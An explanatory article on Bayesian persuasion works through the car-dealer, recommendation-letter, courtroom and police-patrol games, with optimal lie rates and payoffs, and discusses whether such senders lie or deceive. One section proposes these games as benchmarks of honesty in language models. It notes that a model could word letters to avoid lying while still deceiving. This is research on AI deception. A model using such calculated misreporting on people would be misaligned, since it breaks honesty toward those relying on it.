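# Classic Bayesian persuasion games as tests of honesty in language models

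## What is a Bayesian persuasion problem?

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economics and game theory in which one party, the sender, influences the decision of another, the receiver, by controlling what the receiver learns. The sender cannot pay, threaten or overrule the receiver, and can only choose what evidence the receiver will see. The receiver knows that the sender chose this evidence out of self-interest, and interprets it correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its standard form and showed that a sender can often gain even when the receiver makes no mistakes.

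Suppose that 40 of every 100 cars on a used-car dealer's lot are sound and the other 60 have a fault that buyers cannot see. The dealer earns the same commission on every sale. A buyer gains $500 by buying a sound car, loses $1,000 by buying a faulty one, and breaks even by walking away.

The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision, here whether the car is sound or faulty. "Sound" is the *favourable state*, the one in which a fully informed buyer would do what the dealer wants. The *prior* is the probability that the buyer gives to a state before receiving any message. In the model, sender and receiver have the same prior, which here is 0.4 for sound. A buyer who thinks the car is sound with probability $p$ expects to gain $500p - 1000(1-p)$ from buying, which is zero or more only when $p$ is at least 2/3. This is the *threshold belief*, the lowest probability of the favourable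 state at which the receiver does what the sender wants. Since 0.4 is below the threshold, a buyer who has only the prior never buys.

Now suppose the dealer hires an outside garage to inspect each car and give the buyer a slip marked "pass" or "fail". The dealer chooses only which test the garage runs. Each test is a *signalling scheme*, a rule that sets the probability of sending each message in each state. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call the whole scheme a "signal", while computer scientists mostly use that word for a single message.) With a perfect test, the dealer sells the 40 sound cars. With a test that every car passes, the slip carries no information and the dealer sells none. With a lenient test that passes every sound car and one in three faulty cars, the dealer sells 60.

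That result depends on *commitment*. The dealer fixes the scheme before learning the state of any car, the buyer knows the scheme, and the dealer cannot swap the slips afterwards. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) sets out the order of play. The sender chooses a scheme, which is the sender's only decision, and the receiver sees it. Chance then draws the state, and draws a message as the scheme prescribes. The receiver reads the message and acts. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) notes that the sender need not know the state: a doctor can order a test of known accuracy without knowing what is wrong with the patient. Without commitment, a sender who already knows the state can claim anything without penalty, and the game becomes what economists call cheap talk.

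Commitment is a strong assumption, and its defenders justify it by pointing to institutions. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite American prosecutors, who must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and clinical researchers, who must register a trial's design before enrolling patients. Dughmi, in the January 2017 survey *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, adds that a sender who plays many times has a reputation to protect, and that a sender who uses software can publish the code and let receivers audit its output.

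### How a message moves a belief

The buyer's belief after reading the slip is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives it. Write $\mu_0$ for the prior and $\pi(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})$ for the probability that a sound car passes. Then

$$\mu(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})\,\mu_0(\text{sound})}{\pi(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})\,\mu_0(\text{sound})+\pi(\text{pass}\mid\text{faulty})\,\mu_0(\text{faulty})}=\frac{1\times 0.4}{1\times 0.4+\tfrac13\times 0.6}=\frac23 .$$

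All 40 sound cars pass, and so do 20 faulty ones, so 40 of the 60 cars that pass are sound. After a "pass", the buyer's belief that the car is sound is therefore 2/3, which just meets the threshold. After a "fail", that belief is zero, because no sound car ever fails.

The wording of the slip does not affect this calculation. A "pass" gives certainty under the perfect test, a two-in-three chance under the lenient one, and only the prior under the test that every car passes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) states the general principle that a message has no meaning beyond the posterior it induces. It gives the example of a prosecutor who claims guilt in every case. A judge who knows this policy would ignore the claim and rule on the prior alone.

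At exactly 2/3 the buyer is indifferent between buying and leaving. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Dughmi and Xu instead describe the best scheme as sending the false message with a probability "just under" the critical value. The difference is negligible in theory but could matter more in an experiment, where an indifferent receiver may not do what the sender prefers.

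What limits the dealer is an averaging rule. Under the lenient test 60 per cent of buyers hold a belief of 2/3 and 40 per cent hold a belief of zero, and the average is $0.6\times\tfrac23+0.4\times 0=0.4$, which is the prior. Under the perfect test it is $0.4\times 1+0.6\times 0=0.4$ again. This happens for every scheme. The probability of a message $s$ is exactly the denominator in Bayes' rule, so weighting each posterior by the probability of its message cancels that denominator. For any state $\omega$,

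$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\mu(\omega\mid s)=\sum_s \pi(s\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)=\mu_0(\omega),$$

where the last step holds because the probabilities of the messages in a given state add up to one. The sender can therefore spread the receiver's beliefs out but cannot shift them on average. If some buyers are to become more confident than the prior warrants, others must become less so.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of posteriors that obeys this rule "Bayes plausible". They also prove the converse, that for any Bayes-plausible spread there is a scheme that produces it. Their scheme produces a posterior $\mu_s$ with probability $\tau(s)$ by sending message $s$ in state $\omega$ with probability $\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau(s)/\mu_0(\omega)$. If the dealer wants a belief of 2/3 on 60 per cent of cars, a faulty car must pass with probability $\tfrac13\times 0.6/0.6=\tfrac13$, as in the lenient test.

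Spreading beliefs helps the dealer because the buyer's action changes abruptly at the threshold. Lowering a buyer's belief from 0.4 to zero loses no sale, since that buyer would not have bought anyway, and it lets the dealer raise other buyers' beliefs to 2/3. Raising any belief higher would mean that fewer buyers could reach 2/3. The averaging rule also shows that no other test can sell more cars. If the dealer sells a share $q$ of the cars, each of those buyers holds a belief of at least 2/3, so the average belief across all buyers is at least $\tfrac23 q$. That average cannot exceed 0.4, so $q$ cannot exceed 0.6. If 70 cars in 100 had been sound, the prior would already have been above the threshold, and the dealer would have done best to order no test.

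Economists usually make this argument with a graph. They plot the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of that curve at the prior is the most the sender can get. The dealer's plot is a step (no sale below 2/3, a sale from there on), so the curve starts as a straight line from the origin to the top of the step, and its height at the prior of 0.4 is 0.6. Kamenica traces the technique to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s while on retainer to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They were studying what the Russians might learn about the American arsenal from how the Americans negotiated.

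### The sender's problem as a linear programme

The dealer's problem has a drawing because it has two states. For larger problems there is a general statement, and it begins with a simplification. Whatever message the receiver reads, it leads to some action, so one may as well label the message with that action. The sender then needs only as many messages as the receiver has actions, and each message is a recommendation: "buy" for a pass, "don't buy" for a fail. What remains is to make sure that the receiver wants to comply. The *obedience constraint* is the condition that a receiver who understands the scheme does best by following the recommended action. (Dughmi's survey calls the same thing persuasiveness.)

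With that, the sender's best scheme is the solution of a linear programme, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same unknowns:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\omega}\mu_0(\omega)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\omega)\,v(a,\omega)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{\omega}\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,\bigl[u(a,\omega)-u(a',\omega)\bigr]\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every pair of actions } a,a',$$

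$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid\omega)=1\ \text{ and }\ \pi(a\mid\omega)\ge 0\quad\text{for every state } \omega .$$

Here $\omega$ is a state and $\mu_0(\omega)$ is its prior probability. The sender recommends action $a$, and $a'$ is any action the receiver might take instead. The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(a\mid\omega)$ of recommending $a$ in state $\omega$. The sender's payoff is $v$ and the receiver's is $u$. The top line is the sender's average payoff when the receiver follows the recommendation.

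The second line is the obedience constraint. The bracket is the receiver's gain in state $\omega$ from following the recommendation rather than switching to $a'$, and the factor in front is the probability that the state is $\omega$ and the recommendation is $a$. Dividing by the total probability of the recommendation would turn these factors into posteriors, but it cannot change the sign, and omitting it keeps the programme linear. The last line requires the $\pi(a\mid\omega)$ to be probabilities.

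The dealer chooses the probability $x$ of recommending a sound car and the probability $y$ of recommending a faulty one. Counting each sale as 1, the dealer maximises $0.4x+0.6y$. The buyer will obey "buy" only if $0.4x\times 500-0.6y\times 1000\ge 0$, or $y\le x/3$. When this condition holds, the buyer will also obey "don't buy". The dealer's best choice is $x=1$ and $y=1/3$, which sells 60 per cent of cars. The buyer is willing to follow every recommendation, but the average gain is $0.4\times 500-0.2\times 1000=0$, the same as for someone who never saw a slip. With the perfect test, the buyer would have gained an average of 200 dollars per car inspected.

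### Where the three games come from

The first of three textbook cases with this structure is the courtroom example that opens Kamenica and Gentzkow's article. The sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and the receiver is a judge who wants the correct verdict. The judge values convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent equally, so the threshold belief is one half. Both start from a probability of guilt of 0.3. The signalling scheme is the investigation, in which the prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. The prosecutor must report its full outcome. Dughmi and Xu use a prior of 1/3 instead, so the "known" answer depends slightly on which version an experimenter adopts.

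Dughmi's survey gives the example of a recommendation letter, which he says he adapted from Kamenica and Gentzkow. An academic adviser writes to a company about a graduating student, who is excellent with probability 1/3 and weak otherwise. The company gains 1 by hiring an excellent student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and gets 0 if it hires nobody. The adviser gets 1 whenever the student is hired. The threshold is again one half, and the arithmetic is nearly the same as in the courtroom game. However, a forensic laboratory returns whatever result it finds, whereas the adviser already knows the student when he writes the letter, and only the rules of the game stop him from departing from the reporting policy he committed to.

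The police patrol example predates the theory of Bayesian persuasion. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the deterrence of speeding as a metaphor for high-stakes exams, to study whether to announce exactly what an exam will cover. Kamenica recast the model as a persuasion problem. There are $Z$ miles of road and $G$ police officers, with $G < Z$, and each officer can patrol one mile. Speeding is worth $V$ per mile to a driver, and the fine $K$ is larger than $V$. The state is whether an officer is on a given mile, and the prior probability that one is there is $G/Z$. The message is which mile the driver is on, since drivers know how regularly the police patrol each mile.

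For police who want drivers to slow down, the favourable state is that an officer is present. A driver slows down once the probability of an officer reaches $V/K$. The signalling scheme is how predictable the patrols are. They reveal nothing if officers pick a new spot at random each day, and everything if officers always stand in the same places. Kamenica notes that when speeding is tempting enough that drivers would speed everywhere under random patrols, the police do best with patrols that are partly predictable.

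### Why a solved game is useful for testing language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user supplies, called the prompt. Developers then adjust the model, in a stage called alignment training, to favour answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless.

In open conversation, nobody has worked out what a purely self-interested speaker would say, so it is hard to tell how far a model's self-serving statement is from that benchmark. A solved game provides this benchmark. If a language model took the dealer's place and designed the test, a false "pass" rate of zero would be full disclosure, a rate of one in three would be the strategic optimum, and a higher rate would be a mistake against a buyer who understood the scheme. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment can gain at least as much as in any other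 communication game between the same two parties, so a sender who persistently earns more than the optimal payoff with commitment must be facing a receiver who does not reason as the theory assumes.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, used the letter game as a benchmark for simple learning algorithms that use no language. The professor's algorithm chose a signalling scheme from a menu, the recruiter's algorithm received the scheme and the recommendation, and both learned from their rewards over 200,000 interactions. The professor's algorithm settled on two schemes. One recommended every strong student and 45 per cent of the weak ones, close to the theoretical optimum of 50 per cent. The other recommended no strong students and 55 per cent of the weak ones.

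The second scheme is the first with the labels exchanged. The students *without* a recommendation are now all the strong ones plus 45 per cent of the weak, and a recruiter does well to hire exactly those. The two schemes are equally good for an algorithm that attaches no prior meaning to the labels, as Dughmi and Xu's principle implies. But a language model has learned from ordinary English what a recommendation is, and its alignment training may have discouraged false ones, so it might not use an optimal scheme even if it could find one. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play all three games in words, with a written description of the student as the state and a full letter as the message. They steered the models by changing the prompts and compared the outcomes with the known solutions.

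## What is the best strategy for the professor, the prosecutor and the police?

The professor, the prosecutor and the police all face the same problem as the car dealer. Each game has two states and two actions, and the sender wants the same action in either state, so one calculation solves all three games.

Let $p$ be the prior probability of the favourable state and $t$ the threshold belief. Suppose $t$ is greater than $p$, so a receiver who learns nothing refuses. Two messages are enough, one that claims the favourable state and one that denies it. A signalling scheme then consists of the *truth rate* $x$, which is how often the sender claims the favourable state when it holds, and the *lie rate* $y$, which is how often the sender claims it when it does not. Li and colleagues call these the probability of honesty and the probability of lying, though whether a false claim is a lie when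 the receiver knows the scheme is open to dispute.

The receiver complies with a favourable claim if it lifts the posterior to the threshold:

$$\frac{px}{px+(1-p)y}\ \ge\ t \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad y\ \le\ \frac{p(1-t)}{t(1-p)}\,x .$$

The sender wants to make this claim as often as the receiver will believe it, which means maximising $px+(1-p)y$. Raising $x$ helps in two ways, since it adds claims directly and also loosens the limit on $y$. The best truth rate is therefore 1, and the best lie rate is the limit itself:

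$$y^*=\frac{p(1-t)}{t(1-p)} .$$

The receiver then complies with probability

$$p+(1-p)\,y^*=p+\frac{p(1-t)}{t}=\frac{p}{t}.$$

For the dealer's cars, with $p=0.4$ and $t=2/3$, these formulas again give a lie rate of one third and a sales rate of 60 per cent.

The same answer follows more quickly from the fact that at least a share $t$ of all favourable claims must be true, so the sender can make up to $(1-t)/t$ false claims for each true one. A receiver with a threshold of one half tolerates one false claim for every true one, and a receiver with a threshold of 0.9 tolerates one for every nine. If the receiver insists on certainty, the sender's best strategy is full disclosure, with a lie rate of zero.

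The threshold itself comes from what the receiver stands to win and lose. Say that complying, compared with refusing, gains the receiver $g$ in the favourable state and costs $\ell$ in the unfavourable one. Compliance pays once the belief reaches $t=\ell/(g+\ell)$. Under a scheme with a truth rate of 1, the receiver who complies with every favourable claim gains on average

$$pg-(1-p)\,y\,\ell$$

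compared with always refusing. This is $pg$ when the sender is fully honest, it falls in a straight line as the lie rate rises, and it reaches zero exactly at $y^*$.

### The letter

The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, so the threshold for hiring is a one-half probability that the student is strong. The professor can therefore recommend one weak student for every strong one. Of 300 graduating students, 100 are strong and 200 are weak. The professor recommends all the strong students and 100 of the weak ones, a lie rate of 1/2, and the employer hires all 200.

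Without letters, the employer hires nobody and both sides get 0. With honest letters, the employer hires the 100 strong students, and each side gets an average of 1/3 per student. Under the professor's best strategy, the employer also hires 100 weak students, who cancel out the value of the strong ones, so the professor gets 2/3 and the employer gets 0. Between these two cases, if the professor recommends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weak students, Li and colleagues give payoffs of $(1+2\varepsilon)/3$ to the professor and $(1-2\varepsilon)/3$ to the employer. For example, a professor who recommended one weak student in four would get 1/2 and the employer would get 1/6, so both would do better than without letters.

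The professor's payoff rises gradually with the lie rate up to the optimum, then drops to zero. At a lie rate of 0.4 the professor earns 0.6, slightly less than the maximum of 2/3. At 0.6, 120 of the 220 recommended students are weak, so the employer, who knows the scheme, stops hiring and the professor earns nothing.

At exactly 1/2 the employer is indifferent, and the solution depends on what he does then. If he refused to hire, the professor would do better with a lie rate of 0.49 than 0.48, and better still with 0.499, but would gain nothing at 0.5, so no scheme would be best. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore assume that ties go to the sender, which guarantees that an optimal scheme exists. Kamenica points out that a receiver like the employer must follow this rule in any equilibrium that leaves him indifferent, because otherwise the sender would do better by lying slightly less.

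Li and colleagues handle the tie differently across games, requiring the professor's lie rate to be strictly below 1/2 but letting the prosecutor's reach its limit. No experiment could detect the difference this makes to the benchmark. The size of the safety margin matters more. At a lie rate of 0.49, a recommended student is strong with probability 0.505, which would not reassure an employer who is even slightly unsure of the figures. If the employer wanted to be 60 per cent sure before hiring, the professor could make at most two false recommendations for every three true ones. The best lie rate would fall to 1/3, and the employer would hire 5/9 of the students.

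### The courtroom

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the threshold is again one half. The prosecutor's best investigation returns an incriminating result for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, a lie rate of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The judge convicts 60 defendants, although only 30 are guilty. (Kamenica and Gentzkow's phrase "she convicts 60 percent of them" refers to all defendants, not just the innocent ones.) With the prior of 1/3 that Dughmi and Xu use, the courtroom has the same solution as the letter game.

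The prosecutor's payoff is 0 with no investigation, 0.3 with a perfect one and 0.6 with the one that is best for the prosecutor. With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, so she decides 70 of 100 cases correctly and frees 30 guilty people. With a perfect investigation, she decides all 100 correctly. With the prosecutor's best investigation, she again decides 70 correctly, but her 30 errors are all convictions of innocent people.

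The judge is no worse off only because she considers convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one equally bad. If she thought convicting an innocent person was nine times as bad, her threshold for convicting would be 0.9. The prosecutor's best lie rate would then fall to 1/21 and the conviction rate to 1/3, so the prosecutor would gain little over a perfect investigation. The judge would still do no better, by her own standard, than if she acquitted everybody.

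Kamenica and Gentzkow point out two features of this solution. When the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If some guilty defendants had received an exonerating result, the prosecutor could have redesigned the investigation to incriminate them, which would bring more convictions and make an incriminating result more credible. When she convicts, she is only just willing to convict. If she strictly preferred to, the prosecutor could have let the investigation incriminate a few more innocent people. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the first feature holds whenever the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least. The second holds except in special cases that a slight change in the sender's payoffs would remove.

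Under the optimal scheme, the prosecutor never has a reason to break the commitment by investigating further once the first results are in. An exonerating result already proves innocence, and an incriminating one already secures a conviction that more evidence could only put at risk.

*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption made so far that the prosecutor knows the prior. In its version, the judge knows from experience how often defendants are guilty, but the inexperienced prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of them. With the averaging rule, the prosecutor can narrow the prior only to a range. If the judge was exactly half sure of guilt at every conviction and certain of innocence at every acquittal, the prior is 0.2. If she was certain of guilt at every conviction and almost half sure of it at every acquittal, the prior is close to 0.7. The best lie rate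 is 1/4 if the prior is 0.2, but the judge would convict without evidence if the prior is above one half.

A wrong guess within that range can make the strategy fail. A prosecutor who took the prior to be 0.4 would choose a lie rate of 2/3. If the true prior were 0.3, an incriminating result would leave the judge only 39 per cent sure of guilt, and she would acquit everybody. Anyone who designs an experiment around these games faces the same risk, because the textbook lie rate is optimal only if the sender and the receiver both use the textbook prior.

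### The courtroom solution as a picture

The dealer's graph also works for the courtroom, with the judge's belief in guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is again a step, now jumping from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5.

A string stretched tightly over the top of the plot, with one end fixed at the bottom left corner, runs straight from that corner to the top of the step and then lies flat along it. As in the dealer's graph, this curve is the *concave envelope* (Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the concave closure). Its height is $2\mu$ for a belief $\mu$ up to 0.5, and 1 for higher beliefs. At the prior of 0.3, the height is 0.6, which is the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve.

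The string gives the right answer because of the averaging rule. An investigation with two possible results leaves the judge with one of two beliefs, and each belief corresponds to a point on the plot. The same probabilities average both the beliefs and the payoffs, so the prosecutor's average payoff lies on the straight line between those points, directly above the prior.

A perfect investigation corresponds to the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right corner, which has a height of 0.3 at the prior. An investigation that reveals nothing gives the prosecutor the plot's height at the prior, which is zero. The steepest line runs from the bottom left corner to the top of the step. No investigation can do better than the string, because every average of points on the plot lies on or below it.

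The string touches the plot at beliefs of 0 and 0.5, so the investigation should produce those two beliefs. The prior is three fifths of the way from 0 to 0.5, so the judge must reach the higher belief 60 per cent of the time. Half of the defendants in those cases are innocent, so incriminated innocents make up $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ of all defendants. Dividing by the 0.7 who are innocent gives the lie rate of 3/7. For any other threshold $t$, the sloping part of the string has a gradient of $1/t$, so its height at the prior $p$ is $p/t$.

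The prosecutor's gain from persuasion is the gap between the string and the plot, which is widest just below the threshold. With a prior of 0.49, the best investigation raises the conviction rate from zero to 98 per cent, but with a prior of 0.05 the rate rises only to 10 per cent. The gap closes at 0.5. If the judge convicted only when certain, the step would be at the far right of the graph and the string would be the diagonal, so a perfect investigation would be the best one.

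The judge's payoff is her probability of being right, which at belief $\mu$ is $1-\mu$ if she acquits and $\mu$ if she convicts. She chooses the larger, so her payoff graph is a V that falls from 1 at $\mu=0$ to 0.5 at $\mu=0.5$ and rises back to 1 at $\mu=1$. The prosecutor's investigation leads her to a belief of either 0 or 0.5, both on the left arm of the V. An average of points on a straight line stays on that line, so the investigation leaves her expected payoff at 0.7. She would gain only from evidence that sometimes raised her belief above 0.5, where she strictly prefers to convict.

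### The patrols

Suppose the police have $G=10$ officers for a road of $Z=100$ miles, and the fine $K$ is twice the gain $V$ from speeding on a mile. The threshold $V/K$ is then 1/2, and the prior $G/Z$ is 0.1. (The language models played on a three-mile road, but 100 miles makes the arithmetic easier to follow.)

In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, the working paper behind his 2006 article, Lazear (2004) begins by comparing two policies. If the police keep their positions secret, a driver gains $V$ per mile from speeding and faces an expected fine of only $KG/Z=0.2V$, so he speeds everywhere. If they announce their positions, drivers slow down on the 10 patrolled miles and speed on the other 90. Announcing is better here because there are so few officers. Stopping all speeding with secret patrols would take $VZ/K=50$ officers.

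The police do best by announcing a zone of 20 miles and placing their 10 officers at random inside it. Each mile in the zone then has an officer with probability one half, which is just enough to slow drivers down, so they obey the limit on those 20 miles and speed on the other 80. Lazear's more general model allows such zones. He gives the example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced on television before the Fourth of July weekend in 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along the 250 miles of Interstate 80 from San Francisco to the Nevada line.

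The police call 20 miles "patrolled", but only 10 of them have an officer. The road has 90 miles without an officer, so the lie rate in the general formula is 10/90, or 1/9. A higher fine lets the same number of officers deter speeding on more miles. If the fine were five times the gain from speeding, the police could call 50 miles "patrolled", and the lie rate would rise to 4/9. At ten times the gain, they could call the whole road "patrolled", and they would do best to reveal nothing.

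The police could concentrate their patrols at certain times instead of in a certain zone. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with random crackdowns, occasional periods of unusually intense surveillance. Officers who are spread too thinly deter nobody, but a crackdown, much like the zone, concentrates the risk of being caught where it can change behaviour.

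The best strategy also depends on what the police want. Lazear applies the same model to a tax authority that can audit 10 of the 100 items on a return. Taxpayers owe $V$ on each item and must pay $K=2V$ if an audit catches them cheating on it. Secret audits deter nobody but bring in $10K=20V$ in penalties, while announcing the 10 items brings in only $10V$ in honest payments. Lazear concludes that an authority with few auditors must choose between deterrence and revenue. In this simple case, however, the authority can avoid that choice by announcing a zone of 20 items and auditing half of them at random. Taxpayers would then pay honestly on all 20, so it would collect $20V$ and deter more cheating than under either of the other policies.

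### An error in the published solution

Li and colleagues give solutions to the three games in an appendix to the February 2025 version of their paper. Their lie rates and payoffs for the letter and courtroom games agree with the formulas above, but some of their payoffs for the patrol game do not.

The appendix gives payoffs per mile, and each mile on which drivers obey the limit seems to be worth $V$ to the police. For patrols at announced positions, it lists $(Z-G)V/Z$ for the police and $GV/Z$ for the drivers, which are $0.9V$ and $0.1V$ in the example. These entries are swapped. Drivers speed on 90 of the 100 miles, so the $0.9V$ must be theirs and the $0.1V$ must belong to the police. The appendix's formulas for partly predictable patrols confirm this, because they give the reverse assignment when the lie rate is zero.

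The appendix contains another error in the patrol payoffs at the optimum. It lists the police's payoff as $GY/Z+\varepsilon Y$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lie rate and $Y$ is undefined but probably a misprint for $V$. The second term should count only the miles without an officer, so it should be multiplied by $(Z-G)/Z$. This correction lowers the police's payoff in the example from about $0.21V$ per mile to $0.2V$.

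The lie rate itself is correct. The appendix gives it as

$$\varepsilon=1-\frac{VZ-GK}{VZ-VG},$$

which simplifies to $G(K-V)/\bigl(V(Z-G)\bigr)$. That is the general formula with $p=G/Z$ and $t=V/K$, and it gives 1/9 in the example. The mistakes therefore do not affect the benchmark for how often the police should make a false claim. They would matter to anyone who copied the printed payoffs into a new experiment, because police who received the drivers' payoff would have a reason to encourage speeding.

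### Who gains and who loses

The table gives average payoffs per student, per defendant and per mile. The police score 1 for each mile on which drivers obey the limit.

| | Letter | Courtroom | Patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Threshold belief | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Optimal lie rate | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/9 |
| Sender, no information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender, full disclosure | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
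| Sender, optimum | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Receiver, no information | 0 | 0.7 | $0.8V$ |
| Receiver, full disclosure | 1/3 | 1 | $0.9V$ |
| Receiver, optimum | 0 | 0.7 | $0.8V$ |

In all three games the sender does twice as well at the optimum as under full disclosure, because the threshold is one half and $p/t$ is therefore $2p$. The receiver does exactly as well as he would with no information. Under secret patrols, drivers speed on the whole road and pay $20V$ in fines, for a net gain of $80V$. With the optimal zone they speed on 80 miles and pay no fines, so they again gain $80V$. The optimal scheme thus helps the sender without hurting the receiver, compared with giving no information, but the receiver loses everything he would have gained from full disclosure.

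The optimal lie rates differ widely, but in each game exactly half of the sender's favourable claims are false. The professor wrongly recommends 100 students and rightly recommends 100. For the prosecutor the numbers are 30 and 30, and for the police 10 and 10. The lie rate is lowest for the police only because the road has 90 miles without an officer for every 10 with one. A driver told that a mile is patrolled and an employer given a recommendation have equal reason to believe what they hear. Lie rates of 1/9 in one game and 1/2 in another can therefore reflect the same strategy, so any comparison between games has to measure each lie rate against the optimum for that game.

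The payoffs cover only the sender and the receiver. Strong students get jobs whether the professor's letters are honest or optimal, while 100 weak students get jobs only because the professor misreports them. In the courtroom, 30 innocent people go to prison who would have gone free with a perfect investigation or with none. The judge's payoff is still no lower than it would be without an investigation, because the same investigation also convicts 30 guilty people. On the road, the false claims may protect people, since the zone slows traffic on 10 miles where no officer is watching.

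## Does a sender who plays the optimal strategy lie?

Under the optimal strategy, half of the professor's recommendations are false, and the employer knows that half are. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying and deception separately, so whether the professor lies is a different question from whether he deceives the employer.

Sobel defines a lie as a message with an accepted meaning that is false in the state the sender has observed, regardless of the sender's motives or the receiver's reaction. By this definition, the professor lies when he writes "This student is strong" for 100 of his 200 weak students, so the term "lie rate" is accurate.

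A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have brought the receiver's belief closer to the truth. The employer thinks a recommended student is strong with probability 1/2 and an unrecommended one with probability zero. Recommending a weak student is therefore deceptive, because withholding the recommendation would have left the employer certain that the student was weak. Sobel works through an example with this structure and counts the false message as deceptive, even though the receiver applies Bayes' rule without error. Recommending a strong student is not deceptive, because no other message would bring the employer's belief closer to the truth.

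Sobel also calls a message damaging if it leads the receiver to a worse decision in the actual state than some other message would have. A false recommendation is damaging because the employer loses 1 by hiring a weak student and would have lost nothing by not hiring.

### The case that the professor deceives nobody

The opposing argument is that the professor deceives nobody, because the employer knows the scheme. To him, "recommended" means only "strong with probability one half", and exactly half of the recommended students are strong. If the professor explained his policy again, the employer would not change his mind about any of the letters. The letters also leave him no worse off on average than he would have been without them. Sobel reports that the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani take this side. They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior and the sender's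 actual strategy, so on their definition nobody can deceive a receiver who knows both.

Philosophers' definitions give this argument some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a belief that one knows or thinks is false. An employer who thinks the student is equally likely to be strong or weak does not believe that the student is strong, so it is hard to identify a false belief that the professor has caused. Some philosophers also count it as deception to prevent someone from acquiring a true belief, which the professor does each time he recommends a weak student. According to the encyclopedia, however, this may leave a person ignorant without leaving him mistaken.

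The professor may not even be lying. On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement he believes to be false and intends the other person to believe it. A professor whose policy is public cannot expect the employer to fully believe a letter, and he only needs the employer to think it is as likely to be true as false. Other philosophers drop the intention to deceive and instead require that the speaker vouch for the truth of the statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by one of them, Thomas Carson, in which two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits and each knows that the other does so. Carson holds that a negotiator who says "that is the highest I can go" is not lying, because he is not vouching for the statement's truth. Roy Sorensen, who defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, would call some such statements bald-faced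 lies.

The professor's position differs somewhat from the negotiators'. Each negotiator assumes the other's statement is untrue, whereas the employer hires because the letter may well be true. If the professor vouched for nothing, his letters would not change anybody's mind. Under commitment, he vouches that half of the students he recommends will be strong, and he keeps that promise even when a particular letter is false.

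Sobel mentions recommendation letters as a case of lying without deception, but the letters he has in mind differ from the optimal ones. Suppose a professor calls every strong student "brilliant" and every weak one "strong". An employer who knows this habit can work out how good each student is, so the inflated words mislead nobody. In the optimal letters, the professor describes the strong students and half of the weak ones in the same words, so the employer can discount the recommended students as a group but cannot tell which of them to discount. The argument that the professor deceives nobody therefore holds for the group but is much less convincing for any one weak student who is recommended.

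The objection has more force in the courtroom. The judge knows that half of the incriminating results concern innocent people, so her belief is correct on average, but she still sends 30 innocent defendants to prison. Sobel's concept of damage covers her wrong verdicts but not the harm to the defendants, who are neither sender nor receiver.

Yet the prosecutor may not have lied. He reports the full outcome of his investigation, and "the test incriminates the defendant" is true even when the defendant is innocent. For senders with imperfect information, Sobel judges a statement against what the sender observed, and the prosecutor observed an incriminating test. If he did anything wrong, it was choosing a test with so many false positives. The police who announce a 20-mile zone and place 10 officers inside it also say nothing false, provided they claim only to be patrolling the zone. Of the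 three senders, only the professor has to write something he believes is false. The "lie rate" in the general formula therefore measures false statements in the letter game, but in the other two games it may measure only how often true statements support the wrong conclusion.

The professor could avoid lying too, by changing his wording. Instead of "this student is strong", he could write "this student is one of those I put forward, half of whom are strong", which is true of all 200 recommended students. The employer would still face even odds that each one is strong, and would hire the same people. The professor would no longer be lying, but he would still be deceiving the employer in Sobel's sense, which depends on the beliefs that messages produce and not on their accepted meaning. A language model could likewise lower its lie rate by wording its letters more carefully, without giving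 the employer any better information.

Philosophers' definitions of lying also set conditions that a language model may not meet. The speaker must have beliefs, and on the traditional definition must also take the addressee to be a person, which would exclude a letter that one model writes to another. Some philosophers reject the second condition and allow that one can lie to a robot. Experimenters can avoid the question of belief by telling the model whether the student is strong and comparing its letter with what they told it.

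### The letter game without commitment

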